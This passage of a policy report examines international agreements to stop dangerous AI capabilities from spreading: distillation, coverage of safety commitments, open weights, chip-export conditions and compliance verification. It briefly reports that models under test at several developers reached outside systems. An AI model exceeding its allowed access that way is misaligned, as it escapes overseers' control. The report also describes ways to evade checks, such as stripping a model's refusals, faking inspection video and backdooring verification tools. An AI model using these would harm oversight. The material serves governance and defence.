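Even if a developer keeps a model's weights private, others can copy some of the model's abilities by training their own models on its answers, which is called distillation. Screening customers and watching for distillation address this, but neither is a specific commitment in the three documents. Companies do this anyway, because distillation copies their product.

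It is difficult for one company to detect distillation. Each account in Anthropic's complaint could have passed for an ordinary customer's, so the evidence came from patterns across thousands of them, such as shared payment details or similar prompts. A distiller that Anthropic bans can start again at OpenAI or Google unless Anthropic tells those companies what to look for.

Screening can also fail at a trusted partner. *Closing the AI Security Gap* reports that an unauthorised group used a contractor's access to reach Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, on the day Anthropic began its limited release to defenders. Such a group loses the model when the company closes the account, whereas a thief who has the weights can keep using it.

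Warnings help other companies and governments respond to an attack or a leak. In Seoul, companies promised only "to work toward information sharing". In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, announced that its members had agreed to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. Signatories of the Paris Call go further by committing to information sharing, reporting and early warning systems, and they call rapid alerts essential. But in the details they only "recognize the value" of sharing timely information about "serious cyber and AI control incidents" and of exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help, and they set no deadline for reporting.

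The Paris governments made a firmer promise to offer whistleblowers confidential channels. These channels could matter because a company has good commercial reasons to keep quiet about a theft that no customer has noticed. Still, some companies disclose embarrassing incidents voluntarily. Mascellino notes that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI all reported cases in which models under test reached outside systems.

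### Why coverage matters more than strictness

Suppose eight developers each have a model with the same dangerous capability, and each has a 10 percent chance per year of letting it out by any route. If these chances are independent, the capability stays contained for a year with probability

0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43.

Now suppose six of the eight adopt rules that cut their yearly chance to 1 percent, and the other two change nothing. The probability rises to

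0.99⁶ × 0.9² ≈ 0.76.

The two outsiders account for most of the remaining risk. Even if the six made their security perfect, the figure would reach only 0.81. A much looser rule that cut the risk at all eight developers to 3 percent would give 0.97⁸, or about 0.78, slightly better than the strict rule for six. At 1 percent for all eight, the figure would be 0.92.

Assuming independence is optimistic here, because thieves choose their targets. If better security at six companies drove thieves to the other two and doubled the chance of a leak at each to 20 percent, the probability of containment would fall from 0.76 to 0.60. Once an outsider that routinely publishes its weights has the capability, the chance that it spreads is nearly 100 percent, so the probability of containment drops to almost zero whatever the others do. Their precautions still delay the spread until the outsider catches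 up, which has recently taken four to seven months for cyberattack capabilities.

Some of the most important developers are outside these agreements. Neither DeepSeek nor Moonshot, which published Kimi K3.1 Pro, was an original Seoul signatory or signed either of the 2026 documents. Bucknall and colleagues mention a Chinese counterpart, a set of voluntary safety commitments that a government think tank released in 2024 and 17 companies initially signed. Linking these commitments to the Seoul ones might extend coverage faster than persuading each Chinese company to sign a Western text.

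A company's signature is also weak evidence of how it behaves. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* gave failing grades to xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, although xAI and Mistral had signed the commitments in Seoul. The institute campaigns for stricter regulation, and another evaluator might grade the companies differently, but the result suggests that counting signatories overstates the commitments' coverage.

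The strictness of a safety commitment matters most while only one developer has a dangerous capability, because that developer's security and release decisions determine nearly all of the risk. As other developers catch up, which has recently taken months, the number of developers the commitment covers becomes more important.

### The dispute over open weights

Any agreement with broad coverage has to deal with open-weight developers, many of whom believe that publishing model weights makes the world safer. They have a serious case, because outsiders can study an open-weight model, including its internal workings, without the developer's approval. CAISI found the gaps in GLM-5.2's refusals without needing Z.ai's permission. Evaluators of a closed model depend on the company for access, which it may refuse or limit.

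Supporters of open-weight models also argue that they help with defence. A hospital or water company can run one on its own machines and look for flaws in its software before attackers do, without sending confidential code to a foreign supplier. For poorer states, supporters also cite lower prices and independence from foreign suppliers. When the American order of June 2026 cut allied countries off from two Claude models, a ministry running a downloaded model would have kept access to it.

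Those who favour withholding reply that most of these benefits don't require publication to everyone. Companies can give vetted researchers deep access under supervision. *Secure third party access to frontier AI* (2026), from the British defence think tank RUSI, examines this arrangement. Companies can also give defenders access first, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. A capability threshold would also leave most open-weight models unrestricted, so a poorer country could still download any model below it.

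The reply is weakest on independence, because the supplier or its government can withdraw supervised access, and the June order showed that they may do so overnight. States that worry about this would want a guarantee of continued access in return for accepting a threshold.

How long to withhold a model from open release depends on the kind of danger. In cybersecurity, attackers and defenders need nearly the same skills, which are hard to separate from ordinary programming. A permanent ban on openly releasing models above a set level of cyber skill would eventually cover every good general-purpose model. A delay of several months makes more sense, because defenders can use the time to fix their software and then benefit from the open release themselves.

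The case for withholding capabilities indefinitely is much stronger for serious help with biological attacks than for help with cyberattacks. A defender who learns of a new pathogen may need months or years to produce and distribute a vaccine, and few legitimate users need detailed help making a pathogen. Developers can also leave much of the relevant research out of the training text, so that someone who downloads the model has to supply the missing knowledge instead of just removing the model's refusals. An agreement that used the same threshold for both would probably be too strict for cyberattacks or too lax for biology.

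### When safety cooperation spreads capability

Rivals who work together on safety can pass on the abilities they want to contain. Safety research often improves performance. For example, training a model on human ratings of its answers makes it both better behaved and more useful. Testing carries a similar risk, because evaluators have to develop ways of getting the best performance out of a model to find the limits of what it can do. Bucknall and colleagues cite the instruction to "think step by step", which greatly improved models' results on many tasks and later appeared in commercial systems. A good test of a dangerous skill also gives developers who want that skill a way to measure progress.

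Their paper rates four areas of technical work by the risks of sharing them with a rival.

| Area | Advances AI capabilities generally | Helps the rival in particular | Exposes other secrets | Creates openings for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification methods | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols and best practice | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
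| Shared infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluation methods | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

Protocols are the safest area for cooperation because they mostly record what all parties already know. Verification research can be limited to checking claims that both sides have made, though a partner might hide a backdoor in a jointly built tool to fake compliance later. Shared computing clusters are riskier because a partner could use them for other purposes. Joint tests for biological or cyber capabilities may require specialist knowledge that neither government wants to share.

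These ratings are the judgement of 22 researchers and cover only the risks, so an area rated safe to share can still achieve little. They still help sort the obligations above. Standards for securing weights and common definitions of an incident both count as protocols, so rivals could start with those. Joint testing of the most dangerous capabilities, from which each side would learn more, belongs with the riskier work.

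The Paris Call has this problem. Its signatories plan a public repository that could include "red-teaming protocols", which are instructions for attacking a model to expose its weaknesses. They will publish only non-sensitive evaluation findings, but set no such limit on the repository. Developers and criminals outside the agreement could therefore read it too. Making general methods public but keeping biological and cyber tests closed would preserve most of the repository's benefit.

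States have shared safety technology with a rival before. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorisation. According to Bucknall and colleagues, this was possible because both sides gained from preventing an accident and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing weapon secrets. A standard for guarding model weights could meet the same two conditions at level 3, where the attackers are criminals and dishonest employees. Levels 4 and 5 would be harder to agree on because each government would be helping to keep out its own spies.

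## Agreements that make access to chips depend on safety rules

A government or company that stays outside the Seoul and Paris commitments loses nothing. To change that, several writers have proposed that the states that control the supply of advanced AI chips sell them only to states that accept safety rules, and stop selling to any that break them. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is based on a similar bargain over reactors and fuel.

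These agreements depend on how few companies can make advanced AI chips. Nvidia designs most of them, and TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all of the most advanced ones. TSMC needs machines that print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, and only the Dutch company ASML builds them. Haydn Belfield of Cambridge University argues in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that this supply chain is more concentrated than the nuclear one. Each dual-use item that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, whereas many steps in chipmaking have one to three. The controls would also leave most of the chip trade unaffected, because only about one in 400,000 chips is among the most advanced AI chips.

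Buyers also have to keep replacing their chips, because chips wear out and are soon uncompetitive with newer ones. Suppliers can therefore repeat their conditions with each generation.

### Chips for Peace

In his 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech, President Eisenhower promised to spread the peaceful uses of nuclear technology while limiting its dangers. *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) adapts this idea to AI with three commitments. The United States and its democratic allies would be the core members, and most other states could join if they accepted all three commitments.

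Members would commit to regulating frontier AI built or deployed on their territory. The common standards would cover only risks of global catastrophe. Developers or regulators would test each model for dangerous capabilities before deployment. Models without such capabilities would fall under ordinary national policy, while rules would determine whether and how developers could deploy the others. Regulators would find the developers by monitoring the largest users of cloud computing. O'Keefe leaves the content of the standards open, so they might not restrict the publication of weights.

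Under the commitment to benefit sharing, the states that gain most from AI would pay for programmes that help the others, especially poorer members. O'Keefe intends this partly to compensate for the costs of regulation.

The nonproliferation commitment is meant to keep non-members from undercutting the other two commitments. Members would guard their model weights and coordinate their export controls on chips, and might extend the controls to cloud computing and the weights of high-risk models. O'Keefe expects this to begin as "a 21st-century version of COCOM". Unlike the Cold War original, it would admit states that met its conditions, and its procedures would restrain the more powerful members from acting alone.

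A central organisation would issue the standards, and each member would write them into its own law. The organisation's experts would inspect members, and members would also review one another, as countries do in the Financial Action Task Force, which sets international rules against money laundering. A member that persistently broke the standards could be expelled and lose access to advanced chips and models.

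Expulsion would be a serious threat to a country that imports chips but a weak one to a country that supplies them, since no coalition could cut the United States off from Nvidia. O'Keefe acknowledges that the plan works best if private companies do most frontier development and governments regulate them in good faith. A government that builds its own models, or wants its leading company to win a race, has reasons to be lenient.

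### The Secure Chips Agreement

Belfield divides the work among national regulators, an international agency and an export agreement. National regulators would require developers to notify them of any training run above about 10²⁶ FLOP, protect the weights and submit the finished model to independent tests. In time, developers might also need the regulators' approval to begin a run or release a model.

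An International AI Agency would then turn these national rules into common safeguards and check that states and companies followed them. Its mandate, like the IAEA's, would be to spread the benefits of the technology and prevent its misuse. Belfield would start with simple checks, such as whether companies had published the safety policies they promised, and leave inspections of data centres until much later. The IAEA took more than a decade to agree on its model for inspections.

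Under the Secure Chips Agreement, members could not export large quantities of the most advanced chips to a state until the agency had found that state compliant. A state that improved its rules could ask for a new assessment. To make the export restriction enforceable, suppliers would first give every advanced chip an identity number and record each change of owner. If a chip went missing, the last recorded owner would be responsible.

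Making access to chips depend on safety rules is close to a pure nonproliferation control, because any buyer can earn access through a published process. Belfield expects concern about "compute havens" to be a strong motive for joining. These countries would attract companies by having lax rules, as tax havens do, and states that had accepted the burden of regulation would not want to supply them with chips.

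The main weakness of Belfield's plan is now its compute threshold, which would begin extra scrutiny at 10²⁶ FLOP. DeepSeek-V3 used about a thirtieth of that compute, and Kimi K2.5 roughly a seventeenth. A state could therefore comply fully while its companies published strong models that no regulator had tested. Belfield wants the threshold to rise over time so that it covers only the largest systems, which would widen this gap. O'Keefe's plan avoids the problem by judging models on what they can do, although regulators would still need a way to decide which models to test.

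The plan also assumes that the countries supplying chips regulate their own AI companies. When Belfield wrote it, a US executive order required companies to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and the White House Accord of September 2026 is voluntary. An impartial agency might therefore find that the United States, the main supplier of chips, does not meet the safety conditions for buying them.

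### A treaty led by the United States and China

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research organisation, wants a much stricter agreement. It expects superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task, to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with present methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty, written for MIRI, that would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. That halt is the treaty's main purpose, but it also has the strictest rules on chip supply.

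Article III puts an Executive Council in charge, with the United States and China as its first members. The Council decides by consensus, and either country can veto the treaty's technical staff. Article IV bans any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP, less than a third of what DeepSeek-V3 used. Article VIII restricts research that would make general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the United States would give up its lead.

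Under Article VI, the technical staff track every sale of AI chips. They normally approve sales between parties and refuse sales to non-parties. Sales of chipmaking machines need the Council's consensus even when the buyer is a party, because a state could join, build up a chip industry and then leave. To prevent stockpiling, the Council may also limit how many AI chips the world produces each year.

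The treaty also requires authorisation to send non-parties any chip made with 28-nanometre technology or better, which includes chips for many everyday products. The technical staff could approve these sales routinely, but the clause would give the coalition leverage over a non-party's whole economy. Belfield, by contrast, wants controls to exclude ordinary chips.

A party may leave under Article XV after 12 months' notice. During that time it must hand over or disable its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment. Article XII allows parties to act against anyone building superintelligence, including states that have not signed. They can start with sanctions and, as a last resort, use sabotage or military strikes.

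Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, but its disputed status makes it hard to include in a treaty with China. Scher and colleagues suggest copying the arrangement used for nuclear inspections. Taiwan accepts IAEA inspections under an agreement with the agency and the United States, although it does not belong to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

The treaty would do less about dangerous capabilities that already exist. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and many of these had open weights. Scher and colleagues accept that nobody can stop people from running them, and would only limit further training. Removing a model's refusals takes far less training than the limit allows, so the limit would not prevent it. None of the treaty's fifteen articles deals specifically with publishing weights, though the cap on training would limit how capable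 new open-weight models could become.

| | Chips for Peace | Secure Chips Agreement | MIRI's draft treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | The United States and democratic allies, then most states that accept the package | Chip-producing allies, then states that the agency finds compliant | The United States and China, then as many states as possible |
| Trigger for denial | Staying outside, or expulsion for breaking the standards | No finding of compliance | Not being a party |
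| What members give up | Freedom to leave frontier AI unregulated, and money for benefit sharing | Secrecy about large training runs, and sales to states without safeguards | Training above the cap, some AI research and unmonitored chip clusters |
| What outsiders are offered | Membership, with subsidised access, technical help or cash | Chips once they comply, and a share in the agency's benefits | Supervised chips once they join, and monitored remote access until then |
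| China | Outside at first, with membership left open | Probably outside, with a route to chips if it can prove compliance | A partner with a veto |

### Whether some states can stay outside

A common objection to MIRI's treaty is that countries outside it could carry on as before. In reply, MIRI concedes that one careless project could cancel out everyone else's restraint. It also expects some researchers to move abroad, and companies outside the treaty to undercut those that bear its costs. Companies facing this competition might then lobby their governments not to join the treaty, or to leave it.

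MIRI nevertheless argues that an agreement can work even if some countries don't join, because most holdouts would not have enough chips. They could not buy more or build the factories to make them, and the ones they had would wear out. If they rented chips in a member state, inspectors would see what they were doing. Members would also forbid their citizens and companies from helping with banned research anywhere, and would pay former AI developers to do safer work, which would make them more expensive for a holdout to hire. If all this failed, members could use sanctions or sabotage.

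Wear alone would not weaken a holdout. Suppose it has 1,000 H100s when the treaty begins, enough for about 3.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 90 days, or three times the treaty's cap. If a quarter of the remaining chips fail each year, it has about 422 left after three years. But if training methods keep improving threefold each year, those 422 chips can do the work of 11,400 at the start. The holdout grows weaker only if

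0.75 × g < 1,

where g is the yearly gain in efficiency. That means g must stay below about 1.33. The denial of chips therefore depends on the ban on research, which is much harder to enforce because a few people can do important work with little equipment. MIRI accepts that progress outside the treaty could eventually cancel the coalition's advantage in computing power, but expects this to take a state with few chips many years.

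A state with its own chip industry is a much harder case. If Huawei's planned 600,000 Ascend processors for 2026 each sustained 3 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, together they could perform 1.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 90 days, enough for 14 training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP. Even 1 percent of the processors could perform 14 times as much computation as MIRI's cap allows. Huawei may well miss its target, but a tenth of the planned processors would still give China enough new chips for one of those runs.

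If China stayed out, the members would have stopped their own training while their strongest competitor continued. MIRI says it is vital that countries with very large numbers of advanced chips join. Its claim that outsiders could hardly make modern AI hardware also assumes that China is a member. The argument for partial membership therefore fails without China, though it is fairly strong if the missing countries are, say, Brazil or Nigeria.

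Both plans built around American allies may have to work without China. O'Keefe expects Chips for Peace to be seriously weakened if China builds an independent chip industry and stays outside. Belfield thinks that hostility between the United States and China, China's objections to the chip controls and Western fears of espionage will probably keep China out of the agency. A coalition of allies could still slow Chinese developers, but if those developers released a model's weights openly, its capabilities could soon reach every country inside the agreement.

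### What states without chips would get

Most countries neither make AI chips nor train frontier models. These agreements would require them to regulate an industry they hardly have and to accept that others decide who may build one. Benefit sharing is meant to make joining worthwhile. O'Keefe lists subsidised use of frontier models, help in adapting them to local needs, dedicated computing capacity for running them, training for local staff and cash. MIRI proposes access to the coalition's computing clusters for socially useful applications, technical help and help with monitoring costs.

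These benefits differ in how much independence they give the recipient.

| Benefit | What the recipient can do | What it keeps if the arrangement ends |
|---|---|---|
| Remote access to a closed model | Use the model within the supplier's limits | Only the results |
| Finished applications, such as a diagnostic tool | Provide a particular service | Any software that runs locally, probably without updates |
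| Supervised computing in a member's data centre | Run or adapt models of its own choice | Any models and data it has copied out |
| Supervised chips on its own territory | The same, under local law | The chips, unless the supplier can disable them |
| Training and cash | Build up its own staff and industry | The skills, and whatever it has bought |

O'Keefe warns that a state might join, collect chips and weights, and then leave with them. A recipient could also misuse shared computing, as India misused its Canadian reactor. Renting 1,000 H100s for a poorer member would cost about $17.5 million a year, assuming $2 per chip per hour, which a rich coalition could easily afford. But the same chips could train a model on the scale of DeepSeek-V3 in about three months, so the supplier would have to check that the recipient was only running models, not training them.

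Remote access avoids this risk because the supplier can end it at any time. That also gives recipients good reason to dislike it, as US allies learned from the order on two Claude models in June 2026. Remote access may satisfy a health ministry that wants a translation service, but a government that fears being cut off in a crisis will probably still want its own chips and models.

A guarantee of supply might help. The IAEA keeps a reserve of reactor fuel in Kazakhstan for states that follow its rules but lose their usual supplier for reasons outside their control. The parties to an AI agreement could set aside computing capacity in several countries on similar terms, so that no single government could withdraw it. The reserve would have to be large enough to run essential services. A ministry that depended on a closed model could make little use of the reserve unless the developer had agreed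 to let the model run there.

Belfield expects critics to call the Secure Chips Agreement discriminatory, as they have the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, because it would divide the world into states that are allowed to have a dangerous capability and states that are not. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, which import many chips but had no effective frontier regulation when Belfield wrote, might resent losing access to them. O'Keefe says many people in poorer countries think the IAEA's programmes have delivered less than they promised, and therefore proposes letting recipient states help design the benefits from the start.

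MIRI's treaty is fairer than the nuclear treaty in that the United States and China would accept the same cap on training as everyone else, whereas the nuclear treaty lets five states keep their weapons. It is less fair in that the two countries could amend it without the other parties' consent, and their inspectors would have to approve all larger training runs below the cap, wherever they took place. Companies could also keep running their existing powerful models. Since most of those companies are American or Chinese, the halt would preserve the two countries' lead over others while ending their race with each other.

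States that dislike these terms can turn to China. O'Keefe expected Chips for Peace to compete with Chinese technological aid that had fewer conditions. In March 2026 the Carnegie Endowment described growing American concern about India's dependence on Chinese technology, noted the United Arab Emirates' work with China on AI, and warned that American suppliers were running out of time to offer a credible alternative. Countries such as India also want to develop their own systems, so American and Chinese suppliers may both lose customers to local suppliers.

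Chinese models are currently a stronger attraction than Chinese chips. Huawei has trouble meeting demand at home, so it can't replace Nvidia for many foreign buyers. But a government can run an open-weight model on a single server, and none of the three plans would reliably keep so few chips from a determined buyer. Belfield's export ban applies to large quantities, and MIRI's treaty leaves clusters of up to 16 H100s unmonitored. A state denied chips could therefore probably still use a frontier model that someone else has published, even if it couldn't train its own.

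This gives the suppliers a reason to want China as a partner. If China joined and applied the same conditions to its own exports, a state that refused the safety rules would have nowhere else to buy advanced chips in quantity. If China also accepted limits on publishing dangerous models, that state could not download one instead.

### Pax Silica

The United States already leads Pax Silica, a group of states that coordinate the supply of AI technology. It launched the group in December 2025 to secure the minerals, energy, chips and other inputs that AI needs. According to the Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump's 'Pax Silica' needs to succeed*, the group is meant to build a coalition of trusted partners to compete with China. Carnegie contrasts Pax Silica with the diffusion rule because Pax Silica promises trusted partners access to the "full stack" of AI technology and, as of March,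 had no licensing requirement.

Reports disagree about how many members Pax Silica has. The Atlantic Council counts eleven original signatories. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* lists nine founders, including Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands, with Taiwan, the European Union and Canada as guests. Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026) reports that nine more members joined on 25 June 2026, while Digital Policy Alert, which tracks changes in technology policy, counts ten. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) confirms that the European Union was no longer only a guest.

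A smaller group signed the San Francisco Declaration in November 2026 to combat the unauthorised transfer and misuse of sensitive technology. *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) lists ten signatories: the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and Britain. Taiwan and the Netherlands, the home countries of TSMC and ASML, are not on the list, so the declaration alone does not give its members control of the chip supply. The United States can still influence both companies through its own export controls and bilateral talks.

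The declaration also does not commit its signatories to refusing anyone access to chips. Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) reports that it sets up five working groups to coordinate the protection of strategic technologies and critical infrastructure, and imposes no immediate trade restrictions. Related plans include a $250 million fund and a $50 million project to verify cargo in Panama. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) questions how the governments will finance and monitor these plans. Checking cargo could help catch smuggled chips, but it does not affect what lawful buyers do with theirs.

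The known terms contain no AI safety condition comparable to those in the three proposals. They do not require members to test models for dangerous capabilities, guard model weights to a set standard or keep their companies from publishing them. The State Department issued a separate declaration under Pax Silica in June. According to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026), nearly three dozen countries committed themselves in it to pro-growth policies over strict regulation of AI. Chips for Peace and the Secure Chips Agreement would both require much of the regulation that this declaration discourages.

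China objects to the whole arrangement. *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, calls the signatories an "exclusive small circle" that is politicising and blockading the AI supply chain. "Blockading" is too strong for a declaration that restricts no trade, although American export controls do restrict it. The complaint about exclusion is more persuasive. Membership depends on whether Washington trusts a country, and there is no published safety standard that China could meet to gain admission. Pax Silica is therefore closer to a competitive arrangement than to a nonproliferation regime, even if some of its work also makes smuggling harder.

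Pax Silica also has opponents in countries it is supposed to benefit. *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that tens of thousands of people in the Philippines protested against a planned technology hub about the size of 3,000 football fields. A data centre is not a shared benefit if foreign companies use most of its capacity and local people give up the land. A coalition that offered computing power in return for safety rules would have to settle who could use that computing power before building anything.

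The easiest safety condition to add to Pax Silica would be a security standard for model weights, because the signatories already want to prevent unauthorised transfers, which include model theft. They could require any data centre that receives large numbers of advanced chips to protect model weights from criminal gangs and dishonest employees. The diffusion rule imposed a different form of this requirement on some foreign buyers. A rule against publishing dangerous models would be much harder to agree on, because many of the signatories have endorsed light regulation.

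## How compliance could be checked

Suppliers can make access to chips depend on safety rules only if they can find out whether buyers follow the rules. Checking compliance with an agreement to limit the spread of dangerous AI capabilities would require finding out where the chips are, who rents them, what they compute, whether developers guard their model weights, and whether anyone is doing forbidden research. Chips are the easiest part to check because they are physical objects that few companies make.

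### Registering chips and finding hidden ones

A chip registry lists each advanced AI chip with its serial number, owner and location. Under MIRI's draft treaty, every state would have 120 days to register all its clusters larger than 16 H100s, or the equivalent in other chips. States would update the registry every 90 days and announce any transfer 14 days ahead. Broken chips would stay in the registry until officials certified their destruction, and inspectors would add new chips at the factory.

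A registry needs no new technology and takes mainly staff time. It is weakest for chips that companies have already sold. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) use Epoch AI's data in *How to Catch a GPU* to show that outsiders can trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the company that owns them. They expect investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. If those chips were as fast as the one in the earlier examples, a tenth of them could complete three training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days.

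Hidden chips need a building, electricity and cooling. A data centre with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and has cooling equipment that looks out of place on a building of its size. Governments can look for such sites by satellite without anyone's permission. Joshua Clymer's data-centre classifier, a program cited by Koopmanschap and Barten, detected every site above 10 megawatts in its test but missed all four below. Smaller sites are harder to spot because 1,000 H100s need only the same sort of cooling as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 fit in a 12-metre container.

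Those results apply to sites that nobody is trying to hide. If a state conceals its data centres, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. Even the smallest of these could complete 10²⁶ FLOP in under ten months. But the 10-megawatt limit comes from a single public analysis, and intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

### Checking where a chip is

Once a chip is running, its owner can prove roughly where it is. Each advanced AI chip contains a secret key that identifies it. A landmark server at a known location sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with the key and returns it, and the server measures the round-trip time. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds can be at most 1,000 kilometres away. A slower answer doesn't prove that the chip is farther away,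 because the signal may have taken an indirect route.

A cheater could extract the key and have a different machine answer, or take over the landmark server. If the server's operator estimates distance from typical internet speeds, a fast private line can make a distant chip seem close. The method also cannot track chips in transit, because they are switched off.

Chip tracking is cheap. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) estimate that it would cost under $1 million for the chip software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the servers. The American chip industry's association called chip tracking "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Nvidia's representatives had privately told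 Congressman Bill Foster, a sponsor of the Chip Security Act, that they could do it.

EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* reports that on 30 November Nvidia began requiring newer cloud companies outside the United States to run its location software, which covers more than 100,000 chips. The software may well catch ordinary smugglers, but nobody has shown that it would work against a state determined to evade it.

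### Inspecting data centres

Physical inspection is the most mature method. The operator sends an inventory, and inspectors visit, pick chips at random and compare their serial numbers with the register. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates this as deployable now, but labour-intensive and unable to monitor chips continuously. Cameras and seals can cover the time between visits, as they do at nuclear sites, where the IAEA uses more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals.

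Inspectors can be fooled. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with smuggling servers to China. The men allegedly replaced the smuggled servers with dummies bearing copied serial-number stickers, and one of them allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. Inspectors can guard against dummy servers by switching machines on and using the chips' cryptographic keys to verify their identity.

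Avellar and Grunewald also suggest that inspectors request chips instead of travelling to inspect them. The owner would have 24 to 48 hours to send a few randomly chosen chips to a nearby embassy. If an owner had diverted a tenth of its chips, a request for 30 would include at least one missing chip with probability 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96 percent. Nobody has tried this with AI chips, and embassies would need secure storage and trained staff. Video inspections are cheaper, but an operator might use AI to fake the video.

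None of these checks reveals a site inspectors do not know about. Before the 1991 Gulf War, the IAEA concentrated on the facilities Iraq had declared and missed its secret nuclear weapons programme.

### Who rents the chips and what they compute

A cloud company can search corporate records for a customer's hidden owners before renting them chips. Banks and exporters already run these checks, so the method is ready and fairly cheap. It works poorly against a customer who passes the check and then lets someone else use the account. Auditors could later compare a cloud company's total capacity with what each customer used, but this is still a proposal.

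Establishing what a chip computes is harder. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes "compute accounting", in which a data centre records what its chips do and shows that the unexplained hours are too few for a forbidden training run. A data centre with 10,000 chips, each sustaining 4 × 10¹⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP) a second, would have 21.6 million chip-hours available in 90 days. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take 69 million chip-hours, so the data centre could not complete it in that time. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP would take only 694,000, or 3.2 percent of the total, so auditors would have to account for almost 97 percent of the hours to rule it out.

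Auditors can test the records by repeating a sample of the declared work and comparing the results. They would need a data centre that both sides trusted with the code and data, and none exists yet. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a recorder on the cable that connects a data centre to the outside world. For all traffic, the recorder would store the time and a hash, a short code calculated from the data that does not reveal it. Inspectors could later require the operator to show that its declared work produces the same hashes.

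A simpler approach is to make large training runs impractical by slowing the connections between groups of chips. During training, the chips must repeatedly exchange corrections to the weights. For the trillion-weight model in the earlier example, one full exchange is as large as the model's file and takes more than four hours at one gigabit per second. Chips that only run a finished model need much less bandwidth because they send out text, at a few bytes per word-fragment. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could limit connection speeds with minor changes to existing equipment. The main weakness is that researchers are working on training methods that need less communication, which could get around the limit.

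### Hardware that reports on itself

The flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (FlexHEG) is a proposed device that would automate some compliance checks inside the server. Engineers would seal each AI chip in an enclosure with a second, smaller chip called the guarantee processor. This processor could take snapshots of the AI chip's memory, compare them with the declared work and, if they matched, sign a statement confirming it. Outsiders could check the signature without seeing the model or the data. The processor could also enforce rules directly, for instance by limiting how many other chips the AI chip could connect to. Opening the enclosure would disable the device.

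Scher and Thiergart thought in 2024 that engineers could design and test one version of compliance-checking hardware in under two years and then fit it to existing chips. A year later, Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress on such hardware, and expected a version that could resist state attackers to take another two to five years. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) uses 5 percent of a chip's cost as an illustrative figure for the added cost, or $1,500 on a $30,000 chip.

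The main danger is a hidden flaw in a FlexHEG device, because it would let a cheat produce false statements that looked genuine. Aarne and Petrie propose that inspectors examine one in every thousand finished devices in detail. If a factory had tampered with 1,000 devices, the inspectors would have a 63 percent chance (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of finding at least one, but if it had tampered with only one, the chance would be 0.1 percent. A secret training run requires many compromised devices, while stealing a model's weights might require only one, so FlexHEG is better suited to enforcing training limits than to protecting weights.

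### Whistleblowers, spies and research

Some violations leave little physical trace, but the people involved know about them. Scher lists 28 ways to check a ban on AI research and considers whistleblowers and intelligence gathering the most useful against secret projects. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects through their reports, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. In May 2026 the US Senate passed a bill to reward people who report illegal chip exports, according to *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026). An agreement could also offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families.

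Whistleblower programmes are cheap and could start at once. But they depend on an insider who objects and feels safe enough to talk, and a secret project may have none. The Soviet biological weapons programme, for example, stayed hidden for years despite its huge size.

Intelligence agencies can watch hiring, payments and chip rentals without waiting for someone to volunteer information. This is expensive, but large states already pay for it. An agency may be reluctant to publish its evidence, though, because doing so could expose its sources. If it withholds the evidence, other states would have to take its accusation on trust.

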